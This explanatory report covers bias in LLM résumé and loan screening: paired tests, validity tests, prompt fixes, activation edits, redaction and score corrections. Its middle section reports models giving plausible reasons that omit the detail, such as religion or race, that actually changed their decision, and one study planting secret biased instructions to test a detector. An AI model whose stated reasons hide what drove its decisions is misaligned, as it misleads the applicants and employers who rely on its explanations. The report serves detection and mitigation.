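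The affected positions were popular, so they received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. Equal recommendation rates in these positions would have produced about 11,500 more recommendations for Black applicants and 29,300 more for Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to these positions, but in the paper that figure is the share of Black applicants' applications, and the share of Black applicants is 30.7%.

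Even grouping similar occupations hid most of the gaps. The grouped figures fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for both Black and Asian applicants. The company had also tried to remove adverse impact from each model, and a study it funded had inspected seven of the models and supported this claim. The results of a check during development may not hold for the people who later apply.

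More than 60% of applicants did not say that they belonged to one of the four racial groups, so the researchers expect their figures to understate the problem. They also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so the results show unequal selection rates but not how much of the difference was bias.

Analysing jobs separately leaves fewer applicants in each analysis, which makes a gap harder to detect. If only 30 people from each group had applied for job 1 in the example, z would be about 1.2, and the 15-point gap would not be significant. An employer with few applicants can run a paired test for each job, since it can make as many pairs as it needs.

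### Whether the scores measure quality

A tool that gave every applicant 50 out of 100 would pass every test described so far. A bias test therefore needs to be paired with a second test, which checks whether the tool gives better applicants higher scores.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built such a test without relying on human recruiters, who may be wrong or biased. They started with real job advertisements and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet write a résumé that met all the requirements of each job. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three that the advertisement listed as desirable. Because they made the pairs this way, they knew which résumé in each pair was better.

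They also made pairs of equally good candidates by rewording a résumé and adding names or awards that suggested different races and sexes. The evaluator could choose either candidate or decline to choose. It should pick the better candidate in an unequal pair and decline in an equal one.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for software engineering jobs. The middle column uses anonymised real résumés from a Reddit forum as the starting point.

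| Model | Unequal pairs | Unequal pairs from real résumés | Equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 74 | 66 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 72 | 43 | 96 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 80 | 70 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 96 | 81 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 89 | 90 | 75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (2025) | 90 | 83 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 94 | 90 | 99 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 94 | 87 | 98 |
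| Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 97 | 92 | 95 |

An employer needs both kinds of pair because a tool can do well on one and badly on the other. Llama 3.3 70B looked fair because it treated equal candidates as equal 96% of the time, but it often chose neither when one candidate was clearly better. Gemma 3 12B was good at spotting the better résumé but usually picked a winner even when the candidates were equal.

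These percentages are averages over easy and hard pairs. When the résumés differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% to 90% of cases across all the jobs, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o mini in only 50% to 59%. For most models, nearly all the errors were failures to choose, which a human reviewer could resolve. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, picking the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors.

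When Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose between equally qualified candidates, the models chose white men least often overall, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. A model can be good at recognising qualifications and still favour some groups when candidates are equally qualified, as Claude 4 Sonnet did.

Passing this test is a minimum requirement. It shows that a tool responds to the qualifications in the advertisement, but not that those qualifications predict good work. Real applicants are also rarely so easy to rank. One may have more experience and the other a better degree, and the test has no right answer for such a pair.

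An employer can run a small version of the test with its own applications by deleting one required qualification from each and checking how often the result changes. It can also use the change in score to judge how large a bias is. If changing the name moves the average score by 2 points and deleting a required certificate moves it by 4, the name change has half as much effect as losing the certificate.

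### Why a model's reasons are not a test

Asking the tool why it rejected someone may not reveal prejudice, because a model can produce a reasonable explanation for either decision. The recruiter sees only one of these explanations, just as they see only one version of a summary.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) gives an example in which Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) assessed two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved one and rejected the other. It explained the rejection by saying the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and the approval by saying their creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation cited religion as a factor. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only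 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They used McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction to find details that changed decisions, then checked how often the models cited those details as reasons. They called a bias unstated if the model cited it in at most 30% of the changed decisions. In hiring, five models had an unstated preference for women, and five had an unstated preference for applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The effects were mostly between 3 and 5 points.

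A model whose reasoning mentions race isn't necessarily more biased than one whose reasoning doesn't. One race-related detail appeared in 67.5% of ordinary responses from Grok 4.1 Fast (2025), compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 (2025). In loan decisions, Grok's reasoning often described such details as irrelevant. Of the 30 unstated biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in the other six models, 17 had no significant effect on Grok's decisions, and 10 didn't count as unstated for Grok because its responses mentioned them.

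Other studies also find a loose connection between reasoning and results. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five LLMs and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6 in most cases. At 0.6, one would account for only 36% of the variation in the other. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to choose activities at random. Their choices favoured some activities, but their explanations rarely mentioned this and instead described the choices as random or as their best attempt at randomness.

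A model can leave bias out of its explanation without hiding it on purpose. The explanation is also text the model has learned to produce, and a plausible explanation of a hiring decision mentions skills and experience.

A model's explanations can still suggest what to test. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes justified choosing one of two equal résumés by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. An employer that often sees this reason could format both résumés identically and check whether the model still picks the same one.

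An LLM can also propose cues that a tester might miss. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, one LLM read a sample of applications and suggested details that might matter, and another program made the paired versions. This method showed that Gemma 3 27B (2025) favoured formal writing in loan applications by 4.4 points, and that QwQ-32B (2025) favoured Spanish speakers for a software job that didn't require Spanish. To check the method, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalise certain details, and the method detected 85% of these planted biases.

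Paired versions of an application need checking, because an LLM that rewrites one may change more than the intended detail. An automatic quality check removed 42% of the proposed cues, partly for this reason, and may have missed some flawed ones. The method also doesn't show whether a preference is unfair, so the employer or lender still has to decide that.

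## Reducing bias through the prompt

An employer that finds a bias in its tool usually can't retrain the model, but it can often rewrite the prompt, which is sometimes the source of the bias.

### How prompts add bias

An employer can write bias directly into a prompt. If the prompt says that the company wants "a recent graduate with plenty of energy", a model can mark down a 55-year-old by following the instructions. If the employer uses a vague term such as "culture fit" without defining it, the model fills in a meaning from its training data, and the employer can't check the score against anything in the application.

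An undefined criterion doesn't necessarily produce a larger gap, though. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, five models gave Japanese-style CVs scores from 1 to 10, including one for an undefined "Japanese Workplace Cultural Fit". On cultural fit, candidates with women's names scored 0.14 points higher than identical candidates with men's names. The gap in the main analysis was 0.16 points. The stronger objection to the term is that nobody can say what the score means.

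Examples can also mislead a model. If a prompt's two examples of successful employees are both young men from the same university, the model may treat their age and university as part of the pattern. Good examples are still worth including. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring guides for LLMs, reports that representative examples bring a model's scores closer to human ones, while too much complexity moves them further away.

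Prompts also often contain details that the model doesn't need. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that a previous score left in the prompt makes the next one less independent, so a biased first assessment could carry over into the second. Drawing attention to an irrelevant detail can increase bias. When Keita and colleagues gave models the whole résumé but told them to estimate a salary from the name only, the gap in favour of men grew in eight of ten combinations of model and role. For DeepSeek (2024) in the role of an ordinary recruiter, it grew from 2.3% to 4.5%. The instruction is unrealistic, and the researchers treat it as a stress test.

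The tone of a prompt can also affect bias. Tamkin and colleagues found larger gaps in the decisions of Claude 2.0 (2023) when the person asking sounded anxious to get the decision right, and smaller gaps when the request was a formal bulleted list. The direction of the bias stayed the same even when the request hinted at a prejudice by mentioning a search for a "clean-cut all-American type".

### Improving a poor prompt

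Suppose an employer screens applications for a customer service team leader with this prompt:

> You are a recruiter at a young, energetic company. Rate this candidate from 1 to 100 for overall quality and culture fit. Our best team leaders are people like Tom, who captained his university rugby team, and James, who joined us straight after his degree. An earlier reviewer gave this candidate 55.
>
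> Name: Margaret Osei. Age: 57. Address: 14 Mill Lane. CV: [full text]

The employer should start with the criteria. It can delete "young", "energetic" and "culture fit", and list what a team leader does, such as handling complaints and training new staff. It should also remove the examples of Tom and James, since rugby is irrelevant to both tasks. Any new examples should cover several score levels and different kinds of career.

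It is also better to ask about one criterion at a time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a model's judgement on one criterion changes with the other criteria it scores in the same request. An ordinary program can then add up the scores, using weights the employer chose in advance. This costs more because the model must read each application several times.

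The prompt should also use a short scale and describe each level, which leaves less to the model's interpretation than a scale from 1 to 100, where the model has to determine what separates a 62 from a 68. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Short scales produce more ties, but the employer shouldn't break them with soft ratings or averages of repeated scores, since a tiny preference for one group could then decide who gets an interview.

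The model should also quote its evidence before it gives the score. Each word an LLM writes depends on the ones before it, so a quotation can affect the score only if it comes first. Quotations also make the score easier to check. A program can confirm that the quoted words are in the application, and a recruiter can see whether they support the score. The model could still quote selectively, for instance by leaving out one applicant's best achievement.

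Margaret's name, age and address and the earlier reviewer's score have no bearing on how well she handles complaints, so the employer can replace them with a reference number.

Finally, the prompt should allow the model to answer that the evidence is missing. Otherwise it has to guess, and its guess may depend on what it associates with people like the applicant. Prompts for comparisons should also allow a tie, so that the model doesn't have to make an arbitrary choice. *Beyond the Name* (2026) covers 41,717 résumé comparisons by nine open models, and reports that making the models pick a winner produced an impact ratio of 0.39. The cause was the format and order of the résumés rather than real bias against a group.

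The improved prompt looks like this:

> Assess one requirement for the job of customer service team leader: handling complaints.
>
> First, copy every passage in the application that is relevant to this requirement. Then choose a score:
>
> - 5: has resolved complex complaints and taught others to do so
> - 4: has resolved complex complaints alone
> - 3: has resolved routine complaints alone
> - 2: has resolved routine complaints with help
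> - 1: has worked with customers, but not on complaints
> - 0: has not worked with customers
>
> If the application does not contain enough information to choose a score, write "not stated" and say what is missing. Do not guess.
>
> Application 2041: [work history, training and answers to the job questions]

The employer then has to decide what to do with "not stated". If it counts as zero, applicants who write short CVs will lose out, so it would be better to ask them for the missing information. Some models also too readily use options that let them avoid a judgement. In the validity test by Castleman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B (2024) often declined to choose between two candidates when one was clearly better.

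### How well structured scoring works

Experiments have tested some of these changes for accuracy, but there is much less evidence about their effect on bias. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called RULERS that combines several of them. RULERS turns a scoring guide into a fixed checklist that it uses for every text. The model marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence that a program checks against the text. Finally, RULERS uses 200 human-scored texts to convert the results to the human scale.

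The table shows how well each method agreed with human scores for student essays, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. All four models date from 2024.

| Model | One overall score | Each quality scored separately | Checklist | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
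| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Scoring each quality separately helped all four models, though the largest Llama only slightly. A plain checklist helped only the smallest model and made the largest Llama worse. RULERS did much better than either, but it was the only method in the table that used the 200 human scores. Hong and colleagues report that the adjustment based on those scores doesn't explain the whole improvement, but an employer that copies only the checklist and the quotations would probably see a smaller gain.

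The results also varied by task. When the texts were summaries instead of essays, scoring each quality separately lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.17 to 0.09.

None of this measures bias between groups. A model whose scores are closer to those of human markers may also reproduce the markers' prejudices. A structured prompt is useful mainly because it keeps irrelevant criteria out and makes each score easier to check. The employer still needs a paired test to find out whether the gap between groups has changed.

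### Telling the model not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to discriminate, and early results were encouraging. Tamkin and colleagues added various statements to their requests to Claude 2.0. In one, they told the model that discrimination was illegal. In another, they told it that a technical quirk had forced the user to include the person's full profile, and asked it to decide as if it had seen a version without protected characteristics.

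The researchers measured discrimination as the change in the log odds of a "yes" compared with a 60-year-old white man, so a score of zero means no difference. Each of these two statements reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance of a "yes" into 54%. A model could also reach zero by giving everybody the same answer. To rule this out, the researchers compared decisions with and without the statements and found a correlation of about 0.92. The statements therefore removed most of the measured discrimination and left the decisions largely unchanged.

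However, each of those requests was a single paragraph about a hypothetical person. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still work in more realistic prompts. They used four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. One came from the experiments on Claude 2.0 and prohibited discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups.

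The instructions worked in simple prompts, but not when the prompts included details about a company. In Mistral Small 24B (2025), adding Meta's details raised the gap in favour of Black applicants from 2 percentage points to 11. The gap also depended on the instruction's wording, and reached 15 points with the worst combination of model, company details and instruction.

Every prompt in this experiment contained one of the four instructions, so we don't know how large the gaps would have been without them. The instructions may have helped a little. But employers can't assume that an instruction that worked in a short test prompt will work in the prompts they use.

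The newer paper *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compared prompts with and without an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. It used 60 CVs and 12 pairs of Japanese names. The instruction reduced the average advantage for women from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that could easily be due to chance. With the instruction, the advantage was statistically significant in all five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). In Llama 3.3 70B (2024), it was significant only with the instruction.

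These experiments tested only one wording of the prompt, and another might have worked better. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an employer using a later model would have to run its own test.

### Rules, roles and steps in two languages

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, compared several wordings. They adapted the 70 scenarios from the experiments on Claude 2.0, translated them into Dutch and gave both versions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (2024). The people in the scenarios were 25, 45 or 65 years old, male or female, and from one of six backgrounds, including Turkish, Moroccan and Black American.

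When the prompt stated these details, both models tended to favour women, younger people and Black Americans. Averaged over all the scenarios, the gaps were small, because the models were nearly certain of most answers whoever the person was. The gaps were larger in borderline cases. In ten Dutch scenarios where GPT-4o was less certain, its average probability of "yes" was 19.5 percentage points higher for Black Americans than for white Americans, compared with 3.7 points across all 70 scenarios.

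To test summaries, Huijzer and Chen had the models summarise the scenarios, removed words that revealed the person's group, and asked for a decision based on the summary alone. Almost no differences between groups remained. The one exception, for age in GPT-3.5's English summaries, may have been due to chance, given the number of comparisons. These two models therefore seem to have been much more biased in deciding than in summarising, although Rickman's study of care records shows that other models can produce biased summaries.

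The researchers then tried five ways of reducing the bias in decisions:

- rules saying that the answer must be the same whatever the person's age, name, gender or ethnicity
- a warning about the serious consequences of a wrong decision for someone's life
- the role of an expert in unbiased decisions
- the rules and the role together
- the rules, the role and a list of steps, which told the model to identify the relevant information and then decide only on that basis

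The last of the five instructions was the most reliable, reducing the gap between the most and least favoured groups by an average of about 27%. The instructions generally worked better when the prompt stated the person's group than when only a name suggested it. This is a drawback in hiring, where a name is the more common clue. In English, all five reduced the gap in GPT-4o, but not in GPT-3.5.

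The models had to answer with a single word, so they couldn't write out the steps. A prompt that let them do so might work better, though the evidence on written reasoning is not encouraging either.

### Asking for reasons, fairness or expertise

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which models played a hiring manager. The researchers tested seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and three sizes of Llama 2, on 120 real, anonymised résumés from 24 fields. They signalled gender either by using common male and female names or by adding pronouns to names such as Jordan and Riley.

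The researchers asked the models three separate questions about each résumé: how qualified the candidate was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire them given limited places, and what total pay to offer. The models generally rated women as more qualified and were about 14% more likely to hire them than otherwise identical men. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all fields combined, and the widest in any one field was 11 cents, for consultants assessed by Mistral 7B. Because the models answered each question without access to their other answers, they can't have offered women less to make up for hiring more of them.

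The researchers asked the model to give a reason for its answer, and they added a line to the prompt about upholding the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither change consistently reduced bias, even when the two were combined. They worked best on pay, where the bias favoured men.

The fairness statement sometimes seems to have backfired. When names signalled gender, the difference between men and women in GPT-3.5's hiring decisions had a p-value of 0.01 without the statement and less than 10⁻¹⁸ with it. Gemini's decisions showed no significant difference with or without the statement. Under one of the remedies, Llama 2 13B was three times as likely to hire women as men, the most extreme result in the experiment.

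The overall finding on the remedies is hard to interpret because the researchers defined bias as 1 minus the p-value. A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if there were no bias, and it depends on both the size of the difference and how much the answers vary. A prompt could therefore appear to reduce bias just by making the answers vary more.

Asking for a reason had a much clearer side effect on hiring, making the models 15% less likely to hire anyone when names signalled gender and 26% less likely when pronouns did. When the prompt already contained the fairness statement, the reductions were 40% and 34%. An employer that adds "explain your answer" to a yes-or-no prompt may therefore get fewer candidates without reducing bias.

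Results from newer models are also mixed. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a rationale reduced bias in some of their 18 models and increased it in others, with no significant overall trend. In the tests with Meta's details, written reasoning no longer helped when the prompt became more selective.

Giving the model an expert role is no more dependable. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, changing the role from ordinary recruiter to senior HR expert narrowed GPT-3.5's pay gap in favour of men from 1.4% to 1.0% but widened Llama's from 2.2% to 2.8%. It also changed the pay estimates for both men and women. DeepSeek's average estimate rose by 4.8%, which was more than the gap between men and women.

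Instructions meant to help a particular group are especially risky. Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias differs between generations of models, so a line written to stop an old model from favouring men could strengthen a newer model's bias towards women. A neutral instruction takes almost no effort to add, but the employer should repeat its paired test afterwards and check how many applicants still pass.

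### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model itself. As an LLM processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave a model short texts about Black and white people, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction in the activations that represents race. They did the same for sex.

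While the model assesses an applicant, the edit moves its activations to a neutral point along each direction. For one direction, the formula is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the original activation, u is the direction (with a length of 1), v·u is how far the activation lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the averages are 4 for Black people and 2 for white people, so the midpoint is 3. An applicant whose activation lies at 3.8 moves to 3, and so does one at 2.1. The rest of the activation stays the same. The edit repeats this for every piece of text in every layer.

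The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point, including in the realistic prompts where instructions had failed. The researchers had found the directions using simple artificial texts, so they didn't have to tailor the edit to each prompt. It worked even when the only sign of race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse.

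The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B (2025) and 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B (2024), but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B (2025). It also changed how many applicants some models accepted. With the realistic prompts, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%.

The researchers attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain all of this change. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group would lift the overall rate by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap would add another 6. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient in general. An employer might have to raise its cut-off to compensate.

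The edit has the best evidence of the remedies here for reducing racial and gender gaps in realistic prompts. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an employer has with an open model but not with GPT or Claude. It also covers only characteristics that someone has found directions for. The tests covered only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female), so we don't know how well it would work for age or disability.

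### Removing names and affiliations

An employer can remove names from applications before any model sees them. Applications that differ only in the name then become identical, which removes any bias the name caused. That is why removing names nearly eliminated the advantage for women in the Japanese experiment. The models still gave different scores to 17% of the identical pairs, so removing names doesn't remove random error.

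It can also cause new problems. In the same experiment, the privacy filter replaced each name with a placeholder meaning "private person", and GPT-4o then refused to assess 42% of the applications. A neutral label such as "Candidate 2041" might avoid this, but the experiment didn't include one.

Redaction software can also miss personal details. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes an audit of a CV-sorting tool that redacts CVs before scoring them. On 300 test CVs, the software removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers. It failed to recognise names with a middle initial, so it would have left "Ada K. Lovelace" in place. After the auditors fixed this fault, it removed 96.6% of surnames.

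The benefit was small because the tool hardly responded to names in the first place. Swapping names changed a CV's score by an average of about 0.6 points out of 100, close to the effect of changing the phone number. The swaps moved at most one CV into or out of the top group. Hiding affiliations had about twice as much effect as swapping names. The institutions in the test CVs were invented, so real ones might have had more effect.

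Hobbies, languages and writing style can still reveal an applicant's group after an application is anonymised. But deleting all these clues would remove useful evidence, such as a language the job requires. Similarly, a funder needs to see a research team's track record.

By removing context, redaction can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose an applicant explains a year without work as maternity leave. If the software deletes the explanation because it reveals her sex, her application shows only an unexplained gap, and the model may mark her down for it.

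Replacing a detail with a more general one often works better than deleting it. "Maternity leave" can become "approved leave", and "treasurer of the Nigerian Students' Society" can become "treasurer of a student society", which still shows that the applicant has managed money. This takes more care than deleting names, and an LLM that does the rewriting could introduce its own bias, so someone should compare a sample of the rewritten text with the originals.

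The employer should store applicants' group information separately, where neither the model nor the recruiter has access to it. The employer needs this information to compare selection rates and check whether the anonymised tool still rejects one group more often than another.

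## Correcting outputs and reviewing them

An employer can also correct a model's answers after it has given them. This needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial models as well as open ones. Most corrections involve asking the model again in a slightly different way and combining the answers, which costs more but is easy to automate.

### Changing the cue and asking again

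An employer can run a paired test on live applications as well as on old ones. For each application, the tool would:

1. score it as it arrived
2. score it again with one cue changed, such as the name
3. score the original a second time, to show how much the answer varies anyway
4. flag it if the new cue moves it across the cut-off, or changes the score by more than a repeat usually does.

This triples the number of calls, and a flag doesn't show which answer is right. Many flags will also be noise. GPT-oss-120b (2025) had no clear overall preference, but it gave different answers in 11.7% of the racial pairs that Gao and colleagues tested. At that rate, the check would flag about 47 of 400 applications.

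An employer without time to review the flags could advance an applicant if either version passes. Apart from noise, the result then can't depend on which of the two names the applicant has, because the tool always evaluates both. This rule lets more people through, and it covers only the names tested. Removing the name gives the same protection with fewer runs, so rerunning is most useful for cues that are hard to remove, such as writing style.

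### Averaging over orders and wordings

Suppose a tool reads three CVs in one prompt and scores each out of 100. In every run, it adds 3 points to the first CV and takes 3 off the last. The employer runs it once in each of the six possible orders and averages each CV's scores, so the added and subtracted points cancel out.

| Candidate | Ana first, Chloe last | Chloe first, Ana last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
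| Ana | 78 | 72 | 75 |
| Ben | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Chloe | 75 | 81 | 78 |

If there is one interview place, Ana gets it after the first run. After averaging, Chloe gets it and Ana comes last.

Two runs are enough here because the advantage of coming first equals the disadvantage of coming last. Ben was in the middle both times, so reversing the order wouldn't have helped him if the model scored people in the middle too low. The employer could correct for that by rotating the list until everyone has been in every position, but this takes 20 runs for 20 candidates.

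Scores can also be averaged across different wordings of the prompt. In a study of UK grant proposals, Thelwall and colleagues combined two versions of the background instructions with five versions of the request, then averaged the ten resulting scores. Like a soft rating, this average can separate proposals that would usually get the same whole-number score. For Gemma 3 27B (2025), the ten-score average generally agreed with reviewers better than the average from either set of instructions alone, but it required ten model runs per proposal instead of one.

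Repeating an identical prompt also reduces random error, but it requires many model calls. Roy and colleagues had four models each score 210 résumés 20 times, which took 16,800 evaluations.

### What averaging can't remove

If the model also took 4 points off Ben's score in every run because of his name, he would average 76 instead of 80 and miss the interview. Averaging a thousand runs would not remove the penalty.

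A score can be written as the sum of four parts:

Score = quality as the model judges it + effect of position + random error + preference

Showing the outputs in each order equally often cancels the effect of position. Averaging n independent runs divides the typical random error by √n, so 16 runs reduce it to a quarter. A preference learned from the training data is the same in every run, so averaging does not reduce it.

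Balancing the order therefore did not remove the preference for women that Rozado found or the preference for younger applicants that Bone and colleagues found.

Averaging can even make a preference more decisive, because less random error is left to outweigh it.

### Treating near-equal scores as ties

To avoid this, an employer can treat small differences as ties:

1. Put a sample of applications through the whole scoring procedure twice.
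2. Find the margin that covers 95% of the differences between the two results, say 3 points.
3. Treat everyone within 3 points of the cut-off as tied.
4. Choose among them by human review or by lottery.

The employer should measure the margin from the cut-off, not between pairs of applicants. Otherwise a score of 84 ties with 82 and 82 ties with 80, but 84 doesn't tie with 80.

Maya missed an interview because her name lowered her score by half a point. If scores within 3 points of the 81.4 cut-off were treated as tied, she would still be in contention. The same half point could push someone else below the tied group, but that person would lose only a chance of an interview, which is a smaller loss than the interview Maya missed.

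A lottery among tied applicants can't favour any of them. Thelwall and colleagues note that some funders already choose partly at random among proposals that pass a quality threshold, and they give possible bias as one of the reasons. But if the margin for treating applicants as tied is wide, weaker applicants can beat stronger ones by luck.

### Rescaling against human scores

Models often use a scale differently from people. In one call with 524 engineering and physical sciences proposals, Gemma 3 27B gave an average score of 4.70 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The human reviewers' average was 4.37 and their standard deviation was 0.82. To put the model's scores on the human scale, a funder can use this formula:

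Adjusted score = human average + (model's score − model's average) × (human standard deviation ÷ model's standard deviation)

A model score of 5.0 becomes 4.37 + 0.30 × (0.82 ÷ 0.29), or about 5.2. This adjustment is useful if the funder wants to combine the model's scores with people's scores or compare them with a fixed pass mark. It requires a sample of cases that people have already scored.

The formula does not change the ranking, so a group that the model ranks too low stays too low. It also stretches the model's errors. The correlation between Gemma's scores and the reviewers' averages was only about 0.26, so the best guess at the reviewers' average for this proposal would be about 4.6, not 5.2. If the human scores are biased, matching them more closely does not improve the model's scores.

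A correction for one task may not suit another. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that an LLM scored documents an average of 4.9 points higher than human raters did. Its ranking was closer to theirs on one task (a correlation of 0.79) than on another (0.58). In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), two Gemini models marked 9th-grade essays, but not 12th-grade essays, more harshly than human graders did. Applying the 9th-grade correction to the 12th-grade essays would have made their marks too generous.

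### Combining different models

An employer can also average the results of several models. It should first convert each model's scores to ranks, since models use the same scale differently. A person can then review the applications whose ranks differ most. Each added model raises the cost, and more companies may handle applicants' data.

This works best when the models' biases are unrelated. Suppose the models' biases towards a group vary around zero with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two models' biases is ρ. The standard deviation of the average bias of m models is

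σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m)

If the models' biases have a standard deviation (σ) of 2 points and are uncorrelated, averaging five models reduces σ to 0.9 points. If the correlation between the biases is 0.8, averaging five models reduces σ only to 1.8 points, and averaging a thousand would barely reduce it further.

The formula also assumes that models are as likely to favour a group as to disfavour it, but all ten post-trained models in the experiment by Bone and colleagues disfavoured older applicants. Averaging their callback rates would leave a gap of about 5.5 percentage points, while Qwen 3.5 alone had a gap of about 1 point. Choosing a model with a small bias can therefore work better than combining many models.

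### Checking a summary line by line

A reviewer can check a summary against its source in both directions:

1. Split the summary into single claims.
2. Find the passage that supports each claim, and correct any claim that is stronger or weaker than its source.
3. Go through the source, list the facts that matter for the decision, and check that the summary includes each one.
4. Add what is missing, and delete any judgement that the source doesn't support.

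Software can do much of the first two steps. Only the third step finds omissions, which AI checkers often miss, but it takes about as long as reading the source without a summary. An employer could reserve it for borderline cases and a random sample of the rest. The employer could also require every summary to use the same headings, one for each criterion, so that a missing fact is more likely to leave a visible gap.

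Reviewers should also read the source before the summary where they can. In an experiment with product reviews, *First Impressions* found that AI summaries influenced people most when they were negative and were read before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion. If the same is true of job applications, unfavourable summaries need the most careful checking.

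### Adjusting scores by group

The most direct way to correct a shared preference is to adjust the scores of the group it affects. If a paired test shows that a tool takes 2 points off for names associated with group B, the employer could add 2 points to every group B applicant's score. The employer could go further by ranking applicants only against others in their own group and selecting the same share from each group. This produces equal selection rates whatever caused the original gap.

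The argument for adding the 2 points is that an employer that knows its tool scores one group too low, and uses the scores anyway, is choosing to reject people because of their names. This argument is weaker for equalising selection rates, because some of the gap between groups may reflect a real difference in qualifications.

Even a well-measured correction is only right on average. Suppose the cut-off is 60 and one applicant from each group scores 59. The extra 2 points let the applicant from group B pass, while the other fails. If the tool had not lowered the group B applicant's score, perhaps because the name was unusual, the correction would have created an unfair difference. The bias may also change direction when the supplier updates the model.

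The legal objection is that the employer would be treating individuals differently because of a protected attribute, which is disparate treatment even if the aim is to correct a bias. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, sex or any other attribute that Title VII covers. The text makes no exception for tests that were already biased. An employer might argue that an LLM's rating isn't a "test" in this sense, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

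It is usually safer to make a change that applies to everyone, such as hiding the cue, rewriting a criterion or replacing the model. Such a change can still reduce accuracy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues built a small prediction model for a hiring experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first tried a standard toolkit for reducing bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. They then withheld both details from the model, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 85%. Both figures may overstate accuracy on new applicants, because the researchers had data on only 528 people and set none aside for a final test.

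### How closely people follow a biased tool

Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch any remaining bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested this approach with 528 people recruited online in the US.

Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and showed whether participants were paying attention. Names and roles in organisations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled race. Eight of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status, such as housekeeper.

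Each participant first chose candidates without help, then did three more rounds with recommendations that seemed to come from an AI but that the researchers had set themselves. These recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The severely biased ones included every candidate from one racial group and none from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three embedding models from 2023 and 2024, and also reversed it to favour non-white candidates.

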